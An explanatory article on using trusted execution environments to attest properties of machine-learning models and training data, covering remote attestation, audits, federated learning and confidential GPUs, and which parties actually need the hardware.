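# Proving properties of AI models with trusted execution environments, and who must have the hardware

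## What property attestation is and what the hardware adds

Property attestation is a technical procedure in which a prover shows a verifier that a model or dataset has a stated property, without disclosing the model or dataset. The prover is usually the company that trained the model. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or a prospective customer. The property can be the model's accuracy on a named test or the make-up of its training data.

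Suppose a lender has trained a model to decide on loan applications. A regulator wants to know what share of the training records describe women, since a model trained on few records of women may make bad decisions about them. The records contain real customers' incomes and repayment histories, and the lender is not allowed to hand them over.

Legislators have asked for roughly this kind of evidence. A 2022 bill for a US Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required operators of automated decision systems to track how representative their datasets are. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act required datasets for high-risk systems to have appropriate statistical properties with respect to the people on whom the systems would be used. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) cites both texts and points out that such rules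 did not yet specify how to verify compliance.

The lender could send its records to a certifier whom both sides trust, who would do the counting and sign the result. Hugging Face, which hosts shared models, offers a similar service in which a provider submits a model and the certifier computes some metrics and signs them. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, object that this does not work for sensitive datasets, such as the lender's, because the prover cannot show those to the certifier either.

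### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Every procedure below relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single record in the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. A hash used this way to identify a program, dataset or model is called its measurement.

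A signer uses a secret key to create a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. A certificate is a signed statement, most often that a given public key belongs to a given owner, and relying on it means trusting whoever signed it.

These tools alone do not prove that the lender's figure is correct. Suppose the lender counts 41,000 women among 100,000 records, hashes the dataset, and signs "41 percent" together with the hash. The regulator can now be sure that the lender made the claim, and the lender cannot secretly swap the dataset later, because the hash would no longer match. But the regulator still has to trust the lender's count. The hardware is meant to supply a signer that has access to the records, does the counting itself, and is not under the lender's control.

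### The trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that isolates the code running in it from the rest of the machine and can prove to a remote party what that code is. An enclave is a TEE for a single application, while a confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *LAMINATOR*, by Duddu and colleagues, describes TEEs as providing isolation, secure storage and remote attestation.

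Isolation means that software outside the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines), can neither read the confidential state of the code inside nor interfere with its operation. It has to keep out the machine's owner, because Duddu and colleagues assume a prover who controls everything on its own platform except the TEE. The lender can therefore run the counting program on a server managed by its own administrators and still be unable to change the count.

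Secure storage lets the code inside keep data from one run to the next, again protected from interference by other software. The hardware also guards the attestation key, a private key with which it signs statements about what is running. If the lender could copy this key out of the machine, it could sign any percentage it liked. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) infers that remote attestation always implies some hardware assistance, because the key must be kept secret.

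Remote attestation produces the evidence. Code inside the TEE requests a quote, which is a hardware-signed statement containing the code's measurement and a piece of data the code supplies. A quote from Intel's SGX, the enclave technology Duddu and colleagues used for their prototype, also records version numbers and whether the enclave was running in debug mode. The manufacturer certifies the attestation key that signs the quote, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can trust the signature.

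The regulator then concludes from the valid signature that a genuine TEE produced the quote. The measurement matches a counting program whose behaviour the regulator knows, and that program reports a percentage only after it has counted. So the percentage in the quote is the result of a count.

In its ordinary form, remote attestation is an exchange between two machines and says nothing about datasets. It has three steps:

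1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the prover a fresh random number.
2. **Signed measurement.** The prover's hardware signs the measurement of the installed software together with that number.
3. **Check.** The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the number is its own, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The random number prevents replays. Without it, a prover could save a good answer, install different software, and send the old answer the next time somebody asked.

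Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, a report from IBM's Zurich laboratory, explain where the measurement came from in an earlier generation of hardware. A Trusted Platform Module was a small, cheap security chip built to the specification of an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. When the computer started, the first piece of start-up code measured itself and then the next piece before handing over control. That piece did the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. For each new component with hash $m$, the chip updated a register $r$ by

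$$r \leftarrow h(r, m)$$

where $h$ is a hash function. The final value of $r$ thus depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The platform sent the signed register to the verifier along with a log of the components, from which the verifier could reconstruct the configuration and decide whether to accept it. The chip did not stop malicious code from running. It only made sure that such code left a trace in the register, so that the value no longer matched what the verifier expected.

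The register describes the software only as it was at start-up. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) lists among its assumptions that nobody maliciously overwrites that software afterwards. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this hard to achieve with the operating systems of the time, which attackers could manipulate through security bugs. An SGX quote likewise contains a hash of the enclave's initial memory. The assumption is easier to accept for an enclave, because isolation keeps the operating system out and the verifier has to trust only the code inside, not everything else on the machine.

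### From configurations to properties

Poritz and colleagues call the ordinary procedure "binary attestation" because the verifier checks the exact program files, or binaries. They grant that it is practical inside a company network where every machine has one of a few configurations, but they see three faults in more open settings. The verifier has to know the hashes of every acceptable combination of components. The owner of the machine has to reveal all the software on it, most of which the verifier has no need to know about. And a verifier that accepts only one vendor's hash will reject another vendor's product even if it is just as secure.

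Sadeghi and Stüble were particularly worried about the last of these. They expected Linux and OpenOffice to be shut out of the market, because a content provider that cannot evaluate every operating system at every patch level would accept only a few mainstream ones. They added that a full list of a machine's software helps attackers, and that an ordinary update can lock an owner out of data tied to the old configuration.

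Their remedy was to attest to a platform's properties instead of its configuration. They informally define a property as an aspect of the platform's behaviour with respect to a requirement, such as strict separation between processes. Many different configurations can share a property, and the verifier nearly always wants to know about the property rather than the configuration.

Somebody has to determine which configurations have the property. Sadeghi and Stüble considered it difficult, if not impossible, for a machine to do this automatically, so they used a trusted third party, which evaluates a configuration $S_0$ in advance and signs a property certificate stating that $S_0$ provides property $P$. In the simplest of their designs, the platform's security chip receives the property demanded, the third party's public key, the certificate and a fresh random number. The chip checks that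 the certificate is valid and that it covers both the property demanded and the configuration actually running. Then it signs the property and the random number, but not the configuration. The third party must also be able to revoke a certificate, for example when a newly discovered bug undermines the property.

Others had similar ideas around the same time. The IBM report, dated May 2004, already uses the name "property attestation" and assigns the translation to a "verification proxy" between the two machines. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, compared Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal with the "semantic remote attestation" of Vivek Haldar and colleagues, which also aimed to spare the platform from revealing its detailed configuration. In his account, Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal differed by translating properties into configurations and back.

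Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a simpler version. The verifier receives the signed measurement from the prover and gets the reference values for the property from a trusted authority. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches one of those values, the verifier accepts that the property holds. The verifier sees the measurement, so this version gives up the secrecy that was important in 2004. That matters little to the lender, which wants to hide the customer records but has little reason to hide the program that counts them. An authority still decides which measurements imply the property, so the regulator only has to look them up.

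### The transfer to machine learning

Duddu and colleagues applied property attestation to machine learning in 2023 and say they were the first to do so. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at ESORICS'24* (2024) reports that ESORICS, a European computer security conference, accepted their paper. Duddu and colleagues define property attestation as a technical mechanism that lets a prover prove to a verifier that a distributional property of its training dataset meets a requirement known to both. A distributional property is a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as an average or, in their example, the proportion of women among the records.

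Something changes in the transfer. In the 2004 work the property belongs to the platform and follows from its configuration, so a measurement of the software is enough to look it up. The share of women does not follow from any software. The same counting program will return 41 percent on one dataset and 12 percent on another, with the same measurement both times. The quote therefore has to carry the result of the computation as well as the identity of the program. The program that computes the property and hashes the inputs and outputs is the measurer. For a distributional property, the attestation in *LAMINATOR* has the form

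$$\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{att}}\big(\text{DistAtt},\; P,\; h(D)\big)$$

where $D$ is the training dataset, $h(D)$ its hash, $P$ the value of the property (here 41 percent), and DistAtt a label for the type of attestation. The signature ties the percentage to one particular dataset, and the regulator never sees a record.

The attestation shows that a dataset with a certain hash contains 41 percent women, but not that the records describe real customers or that the lender used them to train the loan model. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations for facts that no computation can establish, such as where data came from. These organisations are a root of trust alongside the hardware manufacturer, and a verifier who trusts neither has no reason to believe any of the claims. Linking the dataset to the model requires a separate attestation, called a proof of training,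 which states that the model resulted from training on the dataset with that hash.

Back in 2023, Duddu and colleagues set four requirements that any mechanism for property attestation should meet:

- **Confidentiality:** the verifier learns nothing additional about the training data.
- **Effectiveness:** the mechanism correctly identifies whether the data meet the requirement, with acceptably few false accepts and false rejects.
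- **Robustness:** false accepts stay acceptably rare even if the prover cheats.
- **Efficiency:** the computation and communication cost an acceptable amount.

Robustness concerns only false accepts, presumably because a cheating lender gains nothing by failing its own test. The confidentiality requirement is also narrow in the 2023 paper, which assumes that the prover gives the verifier full access to the model and keeps only the data secret. In *LAMINATOR*, the model may be confidential too.

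In theory, a TEE does well against this list. The records stay inside the TEE, the count is exact, and a lender can't attest to a false percentage for a given dataset without breaking the isolation or obtaining the attestation key. Duddu and colleagues also expect little extra overhead for a prover that already runs its workload in a TEE.

The 2023 paper nonetheless does not use TEEs, for two reasons. One, given in an appendix, is that TEEs are insecure against a malicious prover because they are susceptible to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory access. This objection is serious because a leaked attestation key would let the lender forge its quotes. Two of the paper's authors, Vasisht Duddu and N. Asokan, have since built on TEEs anyway. Chantasantitam and colleagues, including both of them, acknowledge that attackers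 can use side channels to leak keys, and leave the defences to other work.

The other reason is practical. Duddu and colleagues write that TEEs "may pose a deployment hurdle", because all the provers and the verifier would need one. In the loan market, every lender and the regulator would need suitable hardware. They assert this requirement without arguing for it. The lender clearly needs access to a TEE, since the counting has to happen inside one. It is much less clear why the regulator would need one, since it receives only a signed statement.

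## Which parties need the hardware

A TEE is useful to a party that has to convince someone else of what its own computer did. The lender has to do this because the regulator has no reason to trust the lender's servers. The regulator only has to convince itself, and it can use an ordinary computer that it already trusts. So the claim that all the provers and the verifier need a TEE looks too strong for the loan market, at least as long as the regulator only checks attestation quotes.

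The protocol of Chantasantitam and colleagues includes a prover, a verifier, a trusted authority that supplies reference values, and an initiator that asks the prover for the quote. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

### The prover

The prover needs access to a TEE in every arrangement that relies on quotes. A chip that only kept the attestation key secret would not be enough, because the lender could hand it a false percentage to sign.

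The lender needs the TEE when the computation runs, which may be long before anybody checks the result. It can count records in the TEE at any time, as long as it still has them, but a proof of training requires the training itself to happen inside the TEE. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu et al.) uses separate enclaves to measure the dataset, train the model, evaluate it and answer queries. A lender that trained its model on ordinary servers last year could still use the dataset and evaluation enclaves today. To get a proof of training, it would have to train again, and the new model might differ from the one in use.

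Some claims have several provers. For example, a data vendor might attest to the make-up of a dataset, a lender to the model's training, and a cloud company to individual loan decisions. The verifier in *LAMINATOR* can combine attestations from different provers, and even from different makes of TEE, provided it can validate each one. Hashes link the attestations, so the dataset hash in the vendor's attestation must match the one in the lender's proof of training. Each company needs a TEE for its own step, unless the lender runs all the steps on its own hardware.

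### The initiator and the authority

The initiator sends the prover a request that specifies the operation, includes a challenge, and either supplies the inputs or tells the prover where to get them. It later receives the quote and passes it to the verifier, along with the output if that is not confidential. Chantasantitam and colleagues introduced this role so that property attestation would work without interaction between prover and verifier. For example, a customer may want to verify a model a year after it was trained, when it is too late to send a challenge. The initiator can also publish the attestation in a transparency log, which anyone can consult.

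The initiator doesn't need a TEE for any of this, because changing the signed message it carries would invalidate the signature. It can still choose which messages to deliver. If the lender's own staff act as the initiator, they could have the enclave count five versions of the dataset and then deliver only the most flattering result. A regulator can guard against this by also demanding the proof of training, which contains the hash of the dataset the lender actually used. Extra hardware at the initiator's end would add little.

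The trusted authority does not need a TEE either. Intel and NVIDIA supply reference values for their own components, but someone else has to vouch for the measurer by reading the program and confirming that a given measurement belongs to code that counts women. Duddu and colleagues call this party an endorser. It issues a certificate stating which properties a particular enclave may attest to. In their prototype, the software that packages the enclave hashes the program files at build time, so an endorser with the same files can work out the expected measurement on an ordinary computer. The outside organisations that certify datasets also need no TEE, since they sign with an ordinary key.

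The prover's TEE handles two tasks that could otherwise fall to the authority. The first is linking two types of hash of the same dataset. This is needed when the authority has published an ordinary hash but the prover's software, which reads records from disk in random order, computes a different type. Chantasantitam and colleagues have the TEE compute both hashes from the same data and attest that they do. The second task is vouching for the inputs used in robustness tests, which are altered on purpose to mislead the model. In *LAMINATOR* an enclave generates these inputs, and their hash replaces an outside certificate.

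### Why a verifier that only checks needs no TEE

With a digital signature, the signer needs a secret and the checker does not. The regulator uses four things to check the lender's quote:

- the quote itself, including its signature, which arrives from the lender or the initiator;
- the manufacturer's certificates for the signing key;
- the reference values, from the manufacturers and the endorser;
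- the challenge, which has to be fresh but does not have to stay secret.

The regulator could publish all four without enabling anyone to forge a quote. The rest of the check consists of verifying signatures and comparing values, which any computer can do. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu et al.) describes such a verifier. It takes a set of attestations as text files and a list that maps each enclave's measurement to the claims it may make. The paper reports that checking involves only certificates and that the amount of work does not depend on the size of the model.

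This argument assumes that the prover's hardware signs its measurement. As Chantasantitam and colleagues note, the hardware may instead authenticate the measurement with a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key. The checker needs the same key to test the tag, so it could also produce valid tags. A regulator acting as the checker would have to protect the key about as carefully as the lender's hardware does, and a TEE would be a natural place to keep it.

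Intel's TDX, the confidential virtual machine technology that Chantasantitam and colleagues used, contains a step like this. The processor produces a report protected by such a tag. An enclave on the same machine, called the quoting enclave, checks the tag and turns the report into a signed quote. This check needs protected hardware, but it takes place on the prover's machine. The regulator receives the signed quote and never handles the tag's key.

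The check on the graphics processor is similar. Before a confidential virtual machine hands work to an NVIDIA H100, it must obtain an attestation from the H100 showing that the processor has the expected configuration. The virtual machine acts as a verifier inside a TEE because outsiders will later rely on its check, and they could not rely on one run by the lender's own operating system. The regulator does not need a TEE for its own check as long as no one else relies on the result.

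Customers who also want assurance can check the same quote themselves rather than rely on the regulator. Duddu and colleagues point out that several verifiers can repeatedly verify a signature-based attestation. They contrast this with secure multi-party computation, the general form of secure two-party computation, which requires the prover and verifier to be online together and the prover to retrain the model for each verification.

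A regulator that chose the challenge knows that the quote is recent, but a customer who sees the quote later does not. This hardly matters for a count on a fixed dataset, since 41 percent of the people in the same records will still be women next year. But a customer who wants to know which model is answering queries now has to send their own challenge, which takes only a random number and a network connection.

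### The 2023 sentence and the later papers

The group's later work mostly contradicts the 2023 sentence. Chantasantitam and colleagues place the secret key with the prover and let the verifier check the signature with the corresponding public key. The verifier in *LAMINATOR* is a program that reads files. However, *LAMINATOR* also says that attestations can be "generated and validated by anyone with the requisite hardware". Read literally, this means that validation takes special hardware too. That seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, which reduces verification to certificate checking and gives the quoted sentence as a reason why the approach scales to many parties. "Requisite hardware" most likely means a TEE for those who generate attestations and an ordinary computer for those who validate them.

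Any explanation of the 2023 wording is an inference. Duddu and colleagues may have had a misbehaving verifier in mind. Their main design assumes a verifier that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the training data. The latest version of the paper also discusses a verifier that breaks the protocol, and lists a TEE as one remedy. A verifier that has to prove its good behaviour needs the hardware. However, an earlier version already contained the complaint about "deployability hurdles" without this passage in its discussion section, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

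The wording may also reflect the mechanisms that the paper did build, in which the verifier does a lot of computing. In one of them, the verifier trains practice models on data whose make-up it knows, then trains a classifier to recognise that make-up from a model's parameters. Training 1,000 practice models took between 50 and 173 minutes on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, depending on the dataset. In two-party computation, both parties also compute. Someone comparing TEEs with these methods could easily assume that both parties need the same type of machine. A third possibility is that the wording refers to attestation based on a shared secret key, as in the first step on Intel's hardware.

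The published papers don't settle which of these is right. On any of them, the 2023 sentence is wrong as a general rule, because a party that only checks signed quotes doesn't need a TEE. It is right about parties that must also prove something themselves, which in some realistic arrangements include the regulator or the customers.

### A verifier that receives the model

Duddu and colleagues thought it reasonable in 2023 to give the verifier full access to the model, since the prover wants the attestation to succeed. But a lender may be willing to have its model examined and still worry that the regulator's staff will copy it or that a customer will resell it.

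The lender can then demand evidence about how the regulator will handle the model. The regulator runs an examination program inside its own TEE and sends the lender a quote. The lender checks that the measurement in the quote belongs to a program that tests the model and outputs only the scores. It encrypts the model so that only this program can decrypt it, and sends it to the regulator. The roles are now reversed, with the regulator as prover and the lender as verifier, so only the regulator needs the TEE.

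Whether the lender also needs a TEE depends on what it claims. If the regulator wants to know only the model's accuracy, the regulator's TEE is enough, because the regulator measures accuracy itself. If the regulator also wants to know the share of women in the training data, the lender has to calculate that figure where the records are, so both need a TEE.

A customer that runs a purchased model on its own premises is in the same position as the regulator. If the provider insists on proof that the model stays inside protected hardware, every such customer needs that hardware. The 2023 sentence would be nearly correct if the market worked this way.

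### A verifier with a secret test set

The accuracy attestation in *LAMINATOR* uses a test dataset that the prover holds and an outside organisation certifies as suitable. But a lender that has seen the test in advance can train its model on the answers. The regulator may therefore prefer to keep its test set private, just as the lender wants to keep its model private.

The lender could read a test set sent to its TEE unencrypted. In the protocol of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the lender controls the hypervisor, which receives the request and saves the inputs to disk before the TEE reads them.

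Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the audit in a TEE that protects both sides' data even though the model provider and the auditor do not trust each other. They built a prototype and used it to run typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, in order to show that the approach is feasible. In general terms, an audit of this type takes four steps:

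1. **Agreement.** The lender and the regulator agree on an audit program, and each works out its expected measurement.
2. **Start.** The host starts the program in a TEE. The program generates a key pair, keeps the secret key, and obtains a quote containing the public one.
3. **Loading.** Both sides check the quote. The lender then encrypts its model with the public key, and the regulator does the same with its test set.
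4. **Result.** The program decrypts both, runs the test, and outputs the score in a new quote together with the hashes of the model and the test set.

The lender and the regulator both need to read the test program before agreeing to it, even though each keeps its own input secret from the other. The lender must check that the output cannot contain the model's parameters, since a malicious program could output them instead of a score. The regulator must check that the questions never leave the TEE and that the program scores all of them.

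The audit needs only one TEE, which two verifiers check. The choice of host matters even though the TEE's isolation should in principle keep the machine's owner out, because the host has physical access and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. If the lender hosts the audit, the regulator bears the remaining risk to its test set and to the correctness of the score, and if the regulator hosts it, the lender bears the risk to its model. An independent host favours neither side, but both must trust it not to attack the hardware.

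### Two parties that must convince each other

Mutual attestation is an exchange in which each party sends the other a quote before either sends anything valuable. For example, a credit bureau may hold repayment histories that a lender wants to use to train a model. The bureau will release the histories only to a training program that does not store or export them. The lender will train only on histories that an agreed program has cleaned, because errors in the data would end up in its model. Both parties have to prove what they run, so both need a TEE.

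The two parties to the audit in the previous example also distrusted each other, but they needed only one TEE because they could agree on a single program and bring their data to it. The bureau and the lender could do the same by running the cleaning and the training in one TEE. Mutual attestation is necessary when both have to run their own programs on their own machines, for instance because the bureau serves many lenders from one system.

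The regulator does not have to take part in this exchange. It can receive the two quotes afterwards and check on its office computer that the hash of the cleaned data in one matches the hash of the training data in the other. If the bureau trusts the lender's contract instead of asking for a quote, the lender needs a TEE only to satisfy the regulator.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends the updated model back for another round. Five lenders could build a joint loan model this way without seeing each other's customer records.

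A claim about the joint model depends on what happened at every participant. Consider again the share of women in the training data. If participant $k$ has $n_k$ records, of which $c_k$ describe women, then the overall share is

$$\frac{\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

If 41,000 of one participant's 100,000 records describe women, and 6,000 of another's 50,000 do, the combined share is 47,000 out of 150,000, or about 31 percent. If the second participant has no TEE and simply reports 20,000 women, the calculated share is about 41 percent, which is wrong even though the first participant's quote is still valid. Every participant is therefore a prover for its own data and needs a TEE.

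Each participant also needs a TEE for the training, because training on invented records or sending made-up changes affects the average and thus the model that everyone receives. If the claim covers the final model, the coordinator needs a TEE too, because it could leave out some participants' changes or average them incorrectly. With five lenders and an outside coordinator, six parties then need the hardware.

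Two research systems take this approach. VerifiableFL produces attestations for individual steps of federated training, both at the participants and at the party that combines their work, and an auditor checks how the steps fit together. Rattanavipanon and Nunes apply a related idea to small devices with sensors. Each device uses its processor's security features to prove that the data it sensed went unaltered into its part of the training. With such devices as participants, thousands of them may need the hardware, but the auditor still does not.

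A single TEE would be enough if the participants moved all their records into it. But they would have to send those records off their premises in encrypted form, and many choose federated learning because they cannot or do not want to do that.

### Counting the TEEs

Consider a market of 20 model providers, one regulator and 500 customers, where "a TEE" means access to suitable hardware, however many processors that takes. If every party must have one, as the 2023 sentence implies, the market needs

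$$20 + 1 + 500 = 521$$

If only the provers need a trusted execution environment, 20 are needed. The other 501 parties check quotes on computers they already own, so adding a customer doesn't increase the total. If the providers can all use one host, only 1 is needed. That host must keep the providers' computations separate and have enough capacity for all of them, and the providers must be willing to send it their data.

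Verifiers also need the hardware if they must prove something themselves. If a regulator receives the models and must prove how it handles them, the number of parties that need the hardware rises from 20 to 21. If the 500 customers also receive the models under the same condition, it returns to 521. The hurdle is therefore highest for providers who want to give customers confidential models, and much lower for those who keep the model and send out quotes.

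The table applies each arrangement to this market. It omits initiators and authorities because they do not need a TEE in any arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who needs a TEE | Who needs none | TEEs in the example market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers only check quotes | Each provider | Regulator and customers | 20 |
| Verifiers only check quotes, and the providers share a host | The host | Providers, regulator and customers | 1 |
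| Providers attest to their training data, and the regulator must prove how it handles their models | Each provider and the regulator | Customers | 21 |
| As above, with customers who must also prove how they handle the models | Each provider, the regulator and each customer | Nobody in the market | 521 |
| Audit with a secret model and a secret test set | Whoever hosts the audit | Everyone else | 1 with a common host, 20 if each provider hosts its own |
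| Mutual attestation between each provider and the regulator | Each provider and the regulator | Customers | 21 |
| Federated learning among the providers, with an outside coordinator | Each provider and the coordinator | Regulator and customers | 21 |

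## Which processors and accelerators will do, and who can get them

A lender that has to produce quotes must first choose a machine for the measurer. If its loan model was trained on a table of 100,000 records, a server processor with a TEE is enough, and the lender can use either an enclave or a confidential virtual machine. A lender that has fine-tuned a language model to read applicants' letters also needs a graphics processor (GPU) that can join the TEE. In late 2026, only a few NVIDIA products meet that requirement.

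### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and TrustZone

The TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm run on a machine's main processor. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) points out that this gives them far more computing power than the Trusted Platform Module, the separate chip used in the 2004 proposals. These TEEs differ mainly in how much software runs inside them.

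Intel SGX, which Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* dates to 2015, encloses a single application and leaves the operating system outside. An endorser therefore has to read only the measurer and the libraries it uses. But an enclave cannot call the operating system in the usual way, so developers either rewrite the program or wrap it in a layer that stands in for the operating system.

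Memory was once a severe limit too. The first SGX processors set aside 128 MB for all enclaves together, while Intel's 2021 server processors allow up to 512 GB each. At one kilobyte per record, the lender's table takes up 100 MB, so it fits easily on the newer processors but would have been a tight fit on the first ones.

Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, so the lender can run its existing training software there on an unmodified operating system and only has to add the measurer. The virtual machine has as much memory as the host assigns to it. Chantasantitam and colleagues gave theirs 128 GB, which is too little to hold the largest datasets. The Pile, a text collection for training language models, exceeds 800 GB, so a program has to read it from disk piece by piece.

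Treating an entire virtual machine as the TEE is convenient, but it requires the verifier to trust more software. The operating system and its services are inside the boundary, and a flaw in any of them can undermine the result. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) names this as the drawback of the approach. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that when the component that takes the measurements is inside the virtual machine with the software it measures, there is no method common to all hardware makers for separating the two.

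AMD, Arm and Intel all support remote attestation for their virtual machines, but with different components. AMD uses a Secure Processor on the chip, and Arm uses firmware called the realm management monitor. Intel's TDX uses a quoting enclave that runs on SGX, so a regulator that accepts TDX quotes also relies on SGX.

SGX therefore remains important on Intel's servers, although Intel has withdrawn it from consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of its Core line, which reached desktop computers in 2021. This doesn't affect a lender that buys servers, but a customer who must prove how it handles a purchased model can't do so with an SGX enclave on a recent Intel laptop.

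Arm's TrustZone dates from 2004 and is common in phones and small devices. It divides the processor into an ordinary part and a secure part, which has its own operating system, applications and peripherals. The device maker decides what runs in the secure part and whether that part can attest to anything, so TrustZone is a poor choice for a lender, which wants to load its own measurer on a server. It is more relevant to federated learning on sensors, where the organisation running the scheme can choose the devices and their software.

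| Technology | What it isolates | Work to move existing software in | Memory | What produces the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One application | Rewrite it or add a compatibility layer | 128 MB in total at first, up to 512 GB per server processor since 2021 | An SGX quoting enclave |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Little | What the host assigns | The TDX module and an SGX quoting enclave |
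| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Little | What the host assigns | AMD's Secure Processor |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Little | What the host assigns | The realm management monitor |
| Arm TrustZone | A secure part of the system, with its own operating system | Write for the secure operating system | What the device maker reserves | Whatever the device maker adds |

For counting the women in a table, SGX gives the endorser the least code to read, while a confidential virtual machine saves the lender the most work. A lender that needs a GPU can't use SGX, because an SGX enclave has no operating system kernel. NVIDIA's driver, which secures the connection to the GPU, requires one, according to the paper on output lineage.

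### Why large models also need a confidential GPU

Training or even testing a medium-sized language model on a general-purpose processor takes too long to be practical. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore conclude that a design like *LAMINATOR*, which keeps every computation inside an SGX enclave, cannot run language models with reasonable performance. Memory alone would not keep a model of this size out of a processor's TEE, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model they used takes up 15 GB.

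If the lender's confidential virtual machine passes the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, the lender's administrators, who control that GPU, can read or change anything in its memory. Jang is mostly concerned with theft, because an attacker who can read GPU memory can copy the model. Tampering is worse for an attestation, because the measurer could hash the lender's real model but record the accuracy of a better one that the administrators had swapped in on the GPU.

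A confidential GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and attests to its own configuration. According to Jang, NVIDIA's H100 was the first, and the feature shipped in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. The H100 controls access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents. The A100, from the previous generation, is not an adequate substitute. NVIDIA and Microsoft tried a mode that kept data on it confidential but could not protect the integrity of code or data, which a property attestation requires.

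### The channel between processor and GPU

The virtual machine and the GPU are separate devices, and the hypervisor that connects them is under the lender's control. They have to set up a connection that the hypervisor can carry but not read or alter. With Intel TDX and an H100, as in the prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues, this works roughly as follows:

1. The hypervisor assigns the GPU, in confidential mode, to the virtual machine.
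2. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys under SPDM, an industry standard by which devices authenticate each other. Both now hold session keys that the host does not have.
3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the virtual machine checks it.
4. The virtual machine sends data and programs to the GPU through the protected session, and the GPU returns its results the same way.
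5. The virtual machine includes the GPU's attestation in its own evidence, along with the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The evidence also covers the SPDM session, so the lender can't pass the check with a genuine GPU and then switch to another.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Blackwell GPUs sign with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. The key does the same job as the processor's attestation key, but the verifier has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

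A GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The virtual machine puts encrypted data there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. NVIDIA used this arrangement for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, in its version 580 driver release. NVIDIA also describes direct access with encryption on the link itself, which removes the need for a bounce buffer.

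The regulator needs both attestations. The processor's quote shows which program sent work to a GPU but not whether that GPU keeps administrators out, and the GPU's report shows that the GPU was genuine but not which program used it.

In principle, one TEE on the accelerator could be enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the processor forwards encrypted data it cannot read. This design suits a service that answers queries with a confidential model, but it suits a measurer less well because the processor normally reads files, hashes them and counts records.

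### What the makers supported in late 2026

By late 2026 NVIDIA supported confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. The generation determines how many GPUs one TEE can include, which limits the models a prover can attest to. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB for the parameters alone, more than the 94 GB on the H100 in the prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues.

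| Generation | Products | GPUs in one TEE | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | One, or eight in a special mode | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | RTX PRO 6000 | One | Not applicable |
| Blackwell | HGX B200, HGX B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain |

NVIDIA says that Hopper's Protected PCIe mode places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them under one confidential virtual machine, and that the attestation covers them all. For performance, the mode leaves NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted. A verifier who worries that the prover might tap the wiring should therefore ask which GPU generation produced the attestation.

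Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but software support came later. The version 580 driver release supported one B200 per virtual machine. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not at first get NVLink working in a confidential virtual machine, but later reported success with eight B200s and the version 590 driver. In July 2026 NVIDIA said that the HGX B200 and B300 supported up to eight GPUs together, and it published tests of a 397-billion-parameter language model on a B300 system.

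The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a full rack with 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and by August 2026 described it as in full production. Attesting so many parts at once is harder than attesting one GPU. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June included a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system, and on NVIDIA's approach to using several machines together.

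These limits matter most for a proof of training. Jang wrote in early 2026 that Hopper did not support confidential computing for large-scale training and that Blackwell was beginning to address this. Smaller jobs are feasible on either generation. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a single H100. Khan, Asad and Grunseid ran both training and inference on B200s with TDX in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The lender's fine-tuning job is well within this range, but training a frontier model on thousands of GPUs is far beyond it.

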